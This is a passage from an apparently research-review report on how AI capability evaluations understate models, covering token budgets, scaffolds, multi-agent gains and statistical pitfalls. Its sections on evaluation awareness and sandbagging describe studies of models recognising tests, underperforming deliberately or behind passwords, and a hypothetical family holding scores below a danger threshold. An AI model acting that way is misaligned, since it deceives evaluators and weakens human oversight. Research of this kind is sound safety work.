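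They then compared the ceiling with the scores of the original base models and checked whether it changed over time. For the second check, they divided the models into four periods, from before July 2024 to March 2025. They fitted the ceiling in one period and counted how many models in the next period exceeded it. If the ceiling had not changed, about 2% should have exceeded it.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Gap between base models and ceiling | Ceiling over time |
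|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge in many subjects | Small | Stable |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | Small | Stable |
| BBH | Varied reasoning | Small | Stable |
| MuSR | Multi-step reasoning | Small | Stable |
| IFEval | Following instructions | Large | Rose somewhat, mainly early |
| MATH Level 5 | Competition mathematics | Large | Rose |

With 10²⁴ arithmetic operations of initial training, the estimated ceiling was 56% on MMLU-Pro and 42% on GPQA, so a lack of room for higher scores doesn't by itself explain why the ceilings were stable.

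The pattern suggests a link between hidden capability and later gains across types of task. Someone who tested only base models would have missed a lot of ability in mathematics and much less in knowledge, and mathematics is also where later models exceeded the earlier ceiling. But Zhang and colleagues did not test for such a link, and six benchmarks are few. If two of the six have large gaps and two have rising ceilings, the pairs would coincide by chance 1 time in 15, or about 7%. This calculation also overstates the evidence for a link, because it treats the weaker movement in instruction following as equal to that in mathematics. Developers may simply have put more work into training for mathematics and instruction following, which would both widen the gaps and raise the ceilings.

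Which models exceeded the ceiling matters even more, because better fine-tuning of old base models would be post-release enhancement, while new base models that made better use of the same computation would be growth. The public leaderboard that supplied most of the data closed in March 2025. Zhang and colleagues tested later releases in two groups, those built on base families already on the leaderboard and those built on new ones. The old ceiling still held on most tasks. The notable exceptions were in mathematics and appear to come from new base families. The rise was also concentrated among models that had used the most computation.

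After early 2025, the moving ceiling in mathematics looks mainly like capability growth. Another year of fine-tuning old base models seems to have added little to the best results. The earlier rise also includes some growth, because new families such as Qwen2.5 joined the leaderboard during 2024. When Zhang and colleagues compared models of the same size, the ceilings in mathematics and instruction following rose at first and then tended to level off. Gradually using up a pool of hidden capability would produce this pattern, although the successive periods contained different base models.

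Capability growth can easily be mistaken for post-release enhancement when models of the same size are compared over a longer period. For models with 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), the fitted ceiling rose from 3% to 94% in mathematics and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro between the beginning and the end of the data. Both comparisons mix old and new base models, so someone who downloaded a 13-billion-parameter model at the beginning could not count on improving it that much.

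The data have one large gap for this report, because they would not show gains from a better agent scaffold or a much larger token budget. Zhang and colleagues ran their new models through the leaderboard's standard tests, which measure the effects of training.

### Testing the same model again

The most direct evidence would come from testing a model at release and later retesting it, unchanged, on the same tasks with a technique invented in between. Several cases from 2025 nearly match this design.

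*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) tests Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 on the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. An independent group had generated 32 solutions per problem with each model, let the model pick its best, and had people grade it. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%. Huang and Yang instead had each model write a solution, improve it, search it for errors, and revise it repeatedly. They accepted a solution only after it passed five checks. Each model then solved five of the six problems.

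The gain came partly from extra computation. Gemini could use at most 32,768 tokens of reasoning at a time, which Huang and Yang considered too few for a typical Olympiad problem, and each further step of the procedure gave it a new allowance. A second test suggests that the procedure was not tailored to the six Olympiad problems. The same independent group tested Gemini on a university competition held after Huang and Yang had published their code, and its score rose from 57.7% to 94.5% with the procedure.

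At least part of these large gains is elicitation shortfall. Huang and Yang had been using the error-checking step since well before the Olympiad, and first published their paper in July 2025. GPT-5 came out in August, so anyone testing it at release could have used the method.

The same applies to a result on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to work out an unstated rule for changing coloured grids. ARC Prize (2025), the organisation behind the puzzles, verified that a program by the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%. The program has the model propose, check and refine solutions. Poetiq reported a similar level for Claude Opus 4.5. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reports that Poetiq connected its system to Gemini 3 within hours of the model's release. The method was therefore ready when testers could have used it, so most of the gain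 is shortfall.

But the cost per puzzle rose about 38-fold, from $0.81 to $31, so the gain was post-release enhancement for users who had to wait for lower prices. ARC Prize also notes that such programs are currently specific to one kind of task, which makes the 23-point gain a poor guide to dangerous capabilities. It expects more general versions to move into the developers' own systems. If that happens, the next models' first tests will already include the gain, so what would have been post-release enhancement of one model will look like capability growth in its successor.

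Comparing old and new scores from the same organisation can also mislead. METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose 55% after METR changed both its tasks and its testing software, a rise that could be mistaken for post-release enhancement. In the same update, its estimate for a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR attributes most of the changes in its estimates to the new tasks and random variation, and only a small part to the software. On the original tasks, GPT-4o and o3 did slightly worse in the new software.

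Sometimes the model itself changes but keeps the same name. AISI tested a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and found stronger results than before. The new version was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks, succeeding in six of ten attempts at one and three of ten at the other. AISI warns that later versions of a model can noticeably change estimates of what the best systems can do. Because the model changed between tests, the improvement does not show how much more capability better elicitation would have drawn from the old version.

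AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks the effect of outside scaffolds over a longer period, although again not for one fixed model. On a software benchmark, AISI compared the strongest model in a basic scaffold with the strongest agent built by that date. The difference was largest in late 2024, when scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Historically, the newest model in a basic scaffold had not matched the best agent from the previous generation, so on these tasks outside programmers' scaffolds improved performance more than a new model did.

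The difference has since shrunk. If this is because developers now train models to do what scaffolds used to do, the shortfall and later gains from scaffolds should fall together. But AISI could not distinguish this explanation from two others. The benchmark may have too little room left for higher scores, or outside programmers may not yet have caught up with the newest models, in which case the gains are still to come.

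## Hidden capability and the pace of improvement

Allowing too few tokens lowers newer models' test scores more than older models', but allowing only one attempt or using a plain scaffold often lowers them less. Whether stronger models are harder to test fully therefore depends on what the test set-up lacks. The conjecture about fast-improving families is harder to check, because no study has measured both growth rate and elicitation shortfall for more than a few families. The best available approach is to measure how shortfall changes with capability and work out what that implies for families that improve at different speeds.

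### Twenty times the tokens

The clearest case of a growing shortfall comes from cybersecurity. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), AISI and the security company Irregular each tested models released in November 2025 and earlier ones on some of their own private tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both condensed the record of a run when it became too long for the model to read at once. All the models did better with larger budgets, but the newer ones gained more and kept improving up to larger budgets. About 8% of AISI's tasks could be solved with 50 million tokens but not with 10 million.

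AISI's average run with the 50-million limit cost about $10, and no run cost more than $60. Most attackers could afford that, so the gain counts as elicitation shortfall.

AISI later found that raising the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million per task increased the strongest models' 80% horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14, or log₂(14/2) = 2.8 doublings. Among models released over the past year, the horizon also rose about 60% faster with the larger cap, so the gap between the two measurements has been widening.

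The 14-hour figure is rough. In AISI's earlier description of these tasks, the longest would take an expert 12 hours and only six would take eight hours or more. Even when capped at 2.5 million tokens, Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. AISI can therefore learn little from these tasks about how much extra tokens would help the strongest models. It keeps the cap low partly because the models otherwise succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon.

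A small token budget hurts strong models more than weak ones because long tasks need more tokens. It has almost no effect on a weak model, which would fail the long tasks anyway. AISI fitted a power law relating token use to task length, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. AISI's illustration, with thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and millions for a one-hour task, implies a steeper rise. One of AISI's simulated network attacks would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

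### More tokens, more attempts or more runs

McFadyen and colleagues tested whether this pattern holds in other fields and for other ways of trying harder. Their five main benchmarks were TerminalBench (jobs at a computer's command line), SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software projects), FrontierMath (advanced mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (specialist questions from many subjects) and HealthBench (medical conversations). They used up to 100 tasks from each, but only 12 from FrontierMath.

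Besides raising the token budget, McFadyen and colleagues let the models submit up to 999 answers in a single run. In half of the runs, they told the model after each submission whether its answer was right or, on HealthBench, how many points it had scored. In the other half, the model received only a neutral acknowledgement. Each model made five runs per task in each condition. They also compared one long run with ten shorter runs that shared the same total budget, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. They added AISI's cybersecurity results for ten models to the token-budget analysis only.

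The table gives the average gain from raising the token budget beyond what other evaluators usually allow. The remaining columns give Kendall's tau between a model's release date and its gain from each method. A positive value means that newer models tend to gain more.

| Benchmark | Gain beyond usual budget (points) | Tau: gain per tenfold increase in tokens | Tau: resubmission, without / with feedback | Tau: ten short runs instead of one long run |
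|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity tasks | – | +0.94 | – | – |
| TerminalBench | 1.3 | +0.60 | −0.28 / −0.20 | −0.73 |
| FrontierMath | 11.7 | +0.60 | −0.28 / +0.20 | −0.60 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.3 | +0.20 | +0.07 / +0.07 | −0.33 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.9 | +0.07 | −0.47 / −0.07 | −0.47 |
| HealthBench | 0.3 | −0.07 | +0.33 / +0.20 | −0.47 |

In cybersecurity, each newer model gained more from extra tokens than the one before it, almost without exception. The relation was also positive on TerminalBench and FrontierMath, but close to zero on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench.

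On four of six benchmarks, including the cybersecurity tasks, newer models needed fewer output tokens for the tasks they could solve. If the tasks stayed the same, this would reduce the shortfall caused by a small token budget. But newer models also solved harder tasks, which tend to require more tokens and so increase the shortfall. In cybersecurity, this second effect seems to have been much larger.

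Software tests also benefit from large token budgets, even though the gains on the two software benchmarks were small. The usual budgets for these benchmarks are already large, at up to 7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench and 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on them by about 25%. On TerminalBench, all six models were still improving when they reached the 10-million limit.

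Resubmission helped on every benchmark, adding from 6 points on FrontierMath to 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. But on Humanity's Last Exam and TerminalBench, newer models tended to gain less from it. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that newer models get more answers right the first time, which leaves less room for improvement. If so, this would explain some of the negative correlations.

Ten short runs beat one long run on average on all five benchmarks, with the largest gain on HealthBench (from 50% to 78%). Here too, newer models gained less on every benchmark. Headroom cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, found that successes on a given task tend to come after similar numbers of tokens. Ten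 runs that all stop short of that number will mostly fail.

With only six models, none of the correlations for short runs is statistically significant by itself. Even a tau of −0.73 has a p-value of 0.056. The agreement among the five benchmarks adds less evidence than it seems to, because all five results come from the same six models.

Whether more capable models have a larger or smaller elicitation shortfall seems to depend on which elicitation method the tester underuses. Setting the token budget too low will often understate newer models' capabilities the most, at least on long tasks where the model can check its own work, while skipping repeated attempts will often understate older models' capabilities more. A single correlation between capability and shortfall would average over these cases, and its sign could depend on which methods a study included.

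Even for tokens, the answer depends on what researchers measure. MIRI, a research institute that studies AI risk, found in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that the largest useful token budget has grown over time. The gain per token showed no consistent trend, and performance levelled off at some budget in every period. If that is typical, testers can avoid much of the growing shortfall by raising the budget with each generation until the results stop improving. AISI is working on a rule for this, which would check whether a larger budget still lets the model solve harder tasks.

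AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set. These tasks could be useful to testers, because when a stronger model fails at something an older one could do, the cause may well be a fixable fault in the elicitation.

### From level to rate

So far, the evidence concerns the level of capability. A simple model connects it to the rate of growth. Let *C* be the best horizon that a model could reach at the time of its test, counted in doublings, and let *S* be its elicitation shortfall. Suppose that within a model family

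S = a + b × C

where *b* is the extra shortfall that comes with each extra doubling of capability. If the family's capability grows by *g* doublings a year, then

- its shortfall grows by b × g doublings a year
- its measured capability, C − S, grows by only (1 − b) × g doublings a year.

AISI's two trends give a rough value for *b* if the horizon at 50 million tokens is a proxy for *C* and the horizon at 2.5 million tokens is the measurement. The horizon grew about 1.6 times as fast with the larger budget, so 1/(1 − b) ≈ 1.6 and b ≈ 0.375. Each time the models' capability doubled, the shortfall in the low-budget test grew by about three eighths of a doubling.

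The current gap provides a check on this value. AISI has estimated that horizons double every 40 to 50 days, or about eight times a year, with 50 million tokens. The gap would then widen by about three doublings a year (0.375 × 8). At that rate, the current gap of 2.8 doublings would have taken about a year to grow from almost nothing, which fits AISI's observation that models before November 2025 made less use of large token budgets.

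Two imaginary model families, Ash and Yew, both have a *b* of 0.375 and an *a* of zero. Ash's horizon starts at 4 hours (two doublings above one hour) and doubles four times a year. Yew's starts at 64 hours (six doublings above one hour) and doubles twice a year.

| Year | Ash: capability | Ash: shortfall | Yew: capability | Yew: shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.75 | 6 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 6 | 2.25 | 8 | 3 |
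| 2 | 10 | 3.75 | 10 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 14 | 5.25 | 12 | 4.5 |

An unchanged test becomes outdated twice as fast for Ash, whose gap widens by 1.5 doublings a year, compared with 0.75 for Yew. An allowance for shortfall that was correct for Ash one year would be 1.5 doublings too small the next. But Yew has the larger shortfall for the first two years because it is more capable. Someone who surveyed the two families at the start would conclude that slow-growing families are harder to test, but would conclude the opposite in year 3.

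If *b* is positive and similar across families, the shortfall grows faster in families that improve faster, but its size also depends on how capable the family already is. The conjecture that fast-improving families are the hardest to test fully is therefore too simple.

Both conditions could fail. The estimate of 0.375 comes from the best models of several developers over about a year, and the value within any one family could differ considerably. The value of *b* also depends on the test. A token cap matters little until models can do tasks long enough to exhaust it, so *b* should start near zero and then rise. If models became so capable that only the cap limited them, *b* would approach 1. Testers who raise the cap for each new model could bring *b* down, perhaps to zero. Where newer models need less help from testers, *b* is negative, so the shortfall shrinks fastest in the families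 that improve fastest.

### What weak elicitation used to cost

Scaffolds may now be a case with a negative *b*, although they used to make a large difference. In early 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) forecast how AI agents would score on SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix reported bugs in real software, and on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Their low-elicitation forecast used results from 17 models in one simple scaffold, with at most 50 messages and 2 million tokens per run. Their high-elicitation forecast added the best results on public leaderboards. For both forecasts, they predicted a model's Chatbot Arena rating from its release date, then its benchmark score from that rating. Chatbot Arena is a site where people vote for the better of two answers.

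| | SWE-bench Verified | Cybench |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for January 2026, low elicitation | 54% | 55% |
| Forecast for January 2026, high elicitation | 87% | 66% |
| Date of reaching 90%, low elicitation | January 2028 | June 2027 |
| Date of reaching 90%, high elicitation | March 2026 | December 2026 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the gap between ordinary and best-known results was equivalent to almost two years of progress. On Cybench it was only about six months, which Pimpale and colleagues thought was probably because people had put far less work into eliciting good results there. A small gap can therefore mean that few people have looked for better methods.

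A delay in months also depends on how fast the weakly elicited scores are rising, so it doesn't measure shortfall directly. AISI's gap of 2.8 doublings is large, but horizons measured with 2.5 million tokens have recently doubled every 67 to 91 days. At that pace, they would take only six to eight months to reach the level the models already achieve with 50 million tokens.

The forecasts were uncertain, with a 95% interval of October 2025 to September 2027 for reaching 90% on SWE-bench Verified with high elicitation. Pimpale and colleagues also warned that their method left out gains from letting models compute for longer during a task, which have since become a major source of shortfall in cybersecurity. By around GPT-5's release in August 2025, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was around 75%, according to tdko, a commenter on an internet forum. As expected for a best score, this was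 well above the low-elicitation forecast for January 2026, and the high-elicitation forecast was still within reach. McFadyen and colleagues note that evaluators have been moving to harder tasks as models approach the maximum scores on older benchmarks.

Pimpale and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in their simple scaffold and 62% in the best public one. Not all of this gap would carry over to other tasks, because many of the best scaffolds included instructions written for that benchmark or gave the model more computation. The gap is also specific to its period. AISI's figures for outside scaffolds on a software benchmark peaked in late 2024, shortly before Pimpale and colleagues made their forecasts.

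### Commercial agents and a simple loop

If developers now train models to do what scaffolds used to do, newer models should need less help from testers, and the shortfall from using a simple scaffold should shrink as capability grows.

In February 2026, METR (2026) published a test relevant to this argument. Some readers doubted METR's time horizons because it mostly used two general scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Triframe has copies of the model suggest a strategy, propose several actions and rate them before carrying one out. Anthropic and OpenAI had put much more work into their own coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, which they had optimised for their own models.

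METR measured the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared them with those it had already measured in its own scaffolds. When it repeatedly resampled the data, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Earlier trials with Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max hadn't shown major improvements either.

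For these models, METR probably wasn't missing much by leaving out the best-known commercial agents. The result fits the argument about training, but it doesn't show that the shortfall has shrunk, because METR did not run the same comparison on a range of older and newer models. It also doesn't show that scaffolds no longer matter. In preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe, so a tester who used only one scaffold would have put one model at a disadvantage.

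The commercial agents may also have been at a disadvantage. People normally check these agents' work as they use them, but METR's tasks allow no human help. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more, although there was no user to respond. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes stuck to a poor plan or wasted some of its limited queries. METR thought that extra prompting, for example to discourage the agents from giving up early, might moderately improve the results.

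METR was concerned that Opus 4.5 might need more tokens in Claude Code, so it raised the budget from 8 million to 32 million, but the time horizon barely changed. This matches the small gains that McFadyen and colleagues found on software benchmarks when they increased budgets that were already generous. In its note on metrics of model ability, METR likewise assumes that, on most current tasks, agents' scores level off sooner than people's as spending rises.

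But task length may partly explain the difference between software and cybersecurity. In MirrorCode, a test by the research group Epoch AI, models have to rebuild existing programs from scratch. AISI reports that a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not, on tasks that would have taken an engineer weeks. Better training may have reduced the shortfall from simple scaffolds while longer tasks increased the shortfall from small token budgets. A developer that checked only one of these shortfalls would misjudge the total.

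### Models that recognise a test

Larger budgets and better scaffolds will not reveal a model's full capability if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. If it increases with capability and lowers test scores, it would add to the elicitation shortfall of stronger models.

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that evaluation awareness increases with model size. The researchers studied 15 models with between 0.27 and 70 billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones using a model's internal activity. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen test prompt above a randomly chosen ordinary one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The distance between the best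 probe's score and 0.5 grew with model size, following a power law.

The evidence for that law is weaker than the title suggests. The researchers left the Qwen models, which did not become more aware with size, out of the main analysis because of their unusual results. Taking the best probe from each model may also favour large models, which usually have more layers and so more chances of a high score by luck.

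A larger study, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026), found that the ability to recognise tests was only weakly related to model size. In the study, 37 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen models, judged whether conversations came from a test or real use. A tenfold increase in size raised AUROC by only about 0.07. Training a model to follow instructions raised it by 0.05 to 0.17 within a family, while letting models reason at length made no reliable difference. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people.

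Much of this ability came from recognising the format. When Nayan and colleagues used prompts in which a benchmark-like style no longer indicated a test, the best score fell to 0.622 and several models that had done well dropped to about chance. Instruction training still matters for capability growth, since new models often differ from their predecessors in training as well as in size.

Recognising a test reduces a model's capability score only if the model then performs worse. Nayan and colleagues compared several measures of recognition and behaviour and found that only one of 15 correlations was significant. In one experiment, they gave 35 models harmful requests with different introductions. Telling the models that a grader would assess their answers reduced compliance by an average of 4.8 percentage points, and telling them that the situation was real reduced it by 5.8 points. Because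 the two effects were similar, the first result alone is weak evidence that models hold back when they know they are being watched.

Recognition is nevertheless common enough to disrupt some assessments. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found an internal distinction between test and ordinary prompts in all six models it examined. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested. That verdict would have concerned how the model tends to behave, which a model can change during a test more easily than what it is able to do. None of these studies measures how much capability a test misses because of recognition, so they provide no value for *b*.

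### Underperforming on purpose

*Sandbagging* means deliberately underperforming on a test. To do it unprompted, a model would have to recognise the test, have a reason to score badly, and control its score well enough to avoid suspicion. Greater capability could help a model recognise tests and control its score without giving it a reason to score badly.

Models' control over their scores does seem to improve with capability. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes sandbagging as a way for models to hide what they can do and avoid oversight. The 2026 edition summarises an experiment in which researchers measured models' normal scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and then told them to aim for a particular score. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more susceptible to such prompts. But the researchers asked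 for the low scores, so the experiment shows what the models could do, not what they would choose to do. Complying with such a request also requires following instructions well.

*Propensities Please* (2026) adds a motive for underperforming. The researchers gave a model the goal of helping as many users as possible and told it that a high score on a dangerous-capability test would lead to changes that prevented this. They also instructed it to underperform covertly on such tests. The model then answered questions with and without a label presenting them as a dangerous-capability test. The researchers also trained models on invented documents that supported the label's claim. They used only questions that the same model had answered correctly without the label, to have a known level of ability for comparison. But some drop in accuracy with the label would be expected even without sandbagging,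 because a model that guessed correctly the first time may guess wrongly the second.

Ordinary safety tests have no such baseline. *Propensities Please* notes that sandbagging is hard to detect because it is defined relative to a capability that testers may not know. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team therefore trains five models, some of which perform badly unless the prompt contains a password, and another team tries to identify which ones do so. Exercises like this can show how well a detection method works on known cases, but not whether sandbagging becomes more common as models improve, because the researchers decide which models do it.

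If a model began to sandbag on its own, the effect on measured growth could be severe. A model family that kept its scores just below a danger threshold would have a *b* of 1 from that point on. Its measured capability would stop rising, and the shortfall would widen as fast as its real capability grew. A developer might mistake this for a natural plateau. One warning sign would be that scores levelled off only on tasks the model could recognise as dangerous, while scores on harmless tasks requiring similar skills kept rising.

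## Gains after release and the strength of the model

A developer with both a strong model and a weak one on the market has to judge which will gain more from the scaffolds and tools that other people later invent. There are plausible arguments both ways.

The *leverage* account is that enhancements offer opportunities only a capable model can use. For example, a scaffold that keeps notes for a week-long project doesn't help a model that loses track of its task within an hour. The *repair* account is that enhancements mostly make up for weaknesses, such as unchecked answers or badly formatted output, and strong models have fewer of these left. If leverage dominates, post-release enhancement rises with capability and the most capable models need the largest allowance for it, whereas they need the smallest if repair dominates.

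Most of the relevant experiments used techniques that already existed when the models were released, so the gains they measured are, strictly speaking, elicitation shortfall. These experiments are still the best guide to how strong and weak models would respond to techniques that nobody has invented yet.

### Reasoning in steps and taking a vote

Early research mostly suggested that stronger models gain more from post-release enhancements. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues observed that enhancements often work only once a model is large enough. One of their examples was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user asks a model to reason step by step before it answers. This typically helps larger models more, likely because mistakes accumulate. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will solve a ten-step problem about 11% of the time. At 95% per step, it will succeed about 60% of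 the time.

The survey by Davidson and colleagues also includes weaker models that caught up with stronger ones. GPT-3.5, running in an agent that searched through many possible solutions, did better on a programming test than GPT-4 with basic prompting, although GPT-4 probably took ten times as much compute to train. An enhancement can therefore outweigh a large difference in training compute. But the comparison doesn't show whether GPT-4 would have gained more or less from the same agent, and they left open how the value of an enhancement changes with training compute.

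In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) studied how the gain from an enhancement varies with a model's capability, without training any models. They collected benchmark scores for 77 public models from 21 families and reduced them to three measures of capability, the first of which accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. They fitted two curves relating capability to scores on school mathematics problems, one with an enhancement and one without. The distance between the curves at each level of capability is the expected gain. Curves fitted to the 47 models with the least training compute predicted the scores of the other 30 fairly well.

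The benefit of chain-of-thought prompting grew much more steeply with capability than the benefit of self-consistency, in which the model works through a problem five times and submits its most common answer. The difference makes sense because voting helps only if the model already reaches the right answer more often than any particular wrong one, and it adds little once the model is nearly always right.

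Gains also depended on the kind of capability a model had. Ruan and colleagues found that models with more general knowledge and better programming skills gained more from chain-of-thought prompting, while better common-sense reasoning did not necessarily help. Two models with the same average score could therefore respond differently to the same technique.

### A prediction about scaffolds

Starace set out to test the repair account with current models. Before collecting data, Starace publicly registered a prediction that flagship models would be less sensitive to the choice of scaffold than mid-tier ones, reasoning that elicitation matters less for more capable models.

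One of the three scaffolds was ReAct, a simple loop. In another, the same model acted as planner, actor and rater, and the rater could send the work back for revision. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan and then followed it in a fresh prompt. Each model attempted 53 easier and 86 harder questions three times in each scaffold.

Within the Claude family, the prediction held on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold shrank as the models got stronger. On the harder questions, Opus had the largest gap of the three models.

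But a gap between scaffolds is not the same as a gain. Haiku's gap on the easier questions was large because the plan-first scaffold cut its score in half, from 46% to 23%. Users who found that out would go back to ReAct. For post-release enhancement, the more relevant figure is how much the best alternative added to the basic loop:

| Model | Easier: ReAct score | Easier: gain (points) | Harder: ReAct score | Harder: gain (points) |
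|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 2 | 31% | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66% | 13 | 52% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83% | 1 | 56% | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79% | 6 | 69% | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 4 | 76% | 6 |

On the harder questions, stronger Claude models gained more, as the leverage account predicts, although the confidence intervals for Haiku (10 to 29 points) and Opus (21 to 35) overlap. The pattern does not hold across all five models, since GPT-5.5 had the highest starting score and gained least. The scaffold with a planner, actor and rater clearly helped all three Claude models, but its smaller gains for Gemini and GPT-5.5 could be due to chance. Starace concludes that the model's family mattered more than its tier.

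The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the two structured scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor, so the gains in the table mix the effects of scaffold and tools. On the harder questions, the difference between the two structured scaffolds fell from 26.2 points for Haiku to 3.5 for Sonnet and 1.3 for Opus. The original prediction therefore looks right for the Claude family when the tools are the same. Much of Opus's 28-point gain may have come from the tools.

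Starace also turned off every model's reasoning mode to limit costs. A separate planning step may have replaced some of the reasoning a model would normally do, so the gains could be smaller in ordinary use.

The size of the Claude gaps also depends on how one counts attempts interrupted by a software fault. In the scaffold with a rater, the fault interrupted 43 of Opus's 258 attempts on the harder questions. Counting interrupted attempts as failures reduces the gaps on these questions from 26 to 20 points for Haiku, from 22 to 10 for Sonnet and from 28 to 14 for Opus. Either way, the gap doesn't fall steadily from Haiku to Opus.

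### More agents and the 45% limit

Running several agents on one task is a common enhancement, and there is a well-known rule about which models benefit. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four ways of organising a team. Depending on the arrangement, the agents worked separately, consulted each other or reported to a coordinator. The study covered 260 combinations of models, benchmarks and arrangements, with the same prompts and tools and roughly equal computation.

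The results ranged from an 81% relative improvement on financial analysis to a 70% relative decline on a planning task where each step depended on the one before. On average, extra agents lowered performance where a single agent already solved more than about 45% of the tasks. This fits the repair account, because extra agents can correct a weak agent's many mistakes, but a strong agent makes fewer, so adding agents mostly adds coordination overhead.

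The figure of 45% is less of a natural boundary than it sounds. In the regression behind it, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × z

where *z* is the single-agent score, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect reaches zero at z = 0.040/0.236, or about 0.17. The limit is therefore just above the average score in the data, and a different mix of benchmarks could well move it. The whole regression explains only about 37% of the variation in performance. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, point out that the crucial term, −0.236, is no longer statistically significant after a correction for groups of related observations. Kim and colleagues themselves offer the limit as a practical rule rather than a universal law.

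The rule also assumes a fixed amount of computation, which the agents have to share and partly use for messages to each other. A user of a released model can pay for more computation, so negative returns under a fixed budget don't rule out a gain for someone willing to spend ten times as much.

Much other research has the opposite problem. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi objects that studies often compare a team of agents with a single answer from one model, so the team also gets more attempts and more computation. In data from Choi and colleagues (2025), a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, compared with 71.5% for a debate among five copies of the model. A simple vote among five separate answers, with no debate, reached 74.7%.

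The nine studies in that audit include 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single answer and a vote or similar baseline was also available. In 53 of these, the team had no advantage over the stronger baseline. In 18 comparisons from Kim and colleagues, where teams and single agents had the same limit on steps, teams scored 4.2 points lower on average.

Somebody setting an allowance may not need to know whether a gain came from conversation between agents or from extra attempts, because an attacker can use either. The source does matter if the developer has already allowed for larger token budgets, because a separate allowance for multi-agent scaffolds would then count some of the same gain twice.

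Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also derives a limit that varies with the model and the task. Suppose that after reading its colleagues' answers, an agent with a wrong answer corrects it with probability *a*, and an agent with a right answer abandons it with probability *b*. If a share *p* of the agents start out right, one round of discussion changes that share by

(1 − p) × a − p × b

Discussion helps as long as *p* is below a/(a + b). With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the limit is 75%. A limit of 45% means agents are slightly more likely to spoil a right answer than to correct a wrong one. The calculation assumes that *a* and *b* stay the same however many colleagues are right, which is probably not quite true.

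Still, it shows how leverage and repair can both operate. A stronger model has fewer mistakes to fix, but it may also be better at recognising good corrections, which raises *a*, and at rejecting bad ones, which lowers *b*. Its limit would then be higher than a weak model's. If the agents can check answers against the outside world, for example by running a program, *b* can fall almost to zero, and discussion then helps at nearly any level of ability.

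### A slope that noise can create

Yang and Shi identify a trap for anyone who plots gains against starting scores. A model that is unlucky in the first test looks weak, and then seems to gain a lot when its luck returns to normal in the second. A lucky model looks strong and seems to gain little. Noise alone therefore makes weak models appear to gain more. If β is the true slope and λ is the share of the variation in starting scores that reflects real differences, the slope that a study finds will tend towards

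λβ − (1 − λ)

Suppose an enhancement helps all models equally, so β is zero. A score near 50% on 20 tasks has a standard error of about 11 points. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation twice that, λ is 4/5 and the apparent slope is −0.2. A model that starts ten points lower will then seem to gain two points more. Kim and colleagues' regression predicts scores rather than gains, so this effect doesn't directly refute the regression. However, they used only 20 tasks per combination when they checked the rule on further results.

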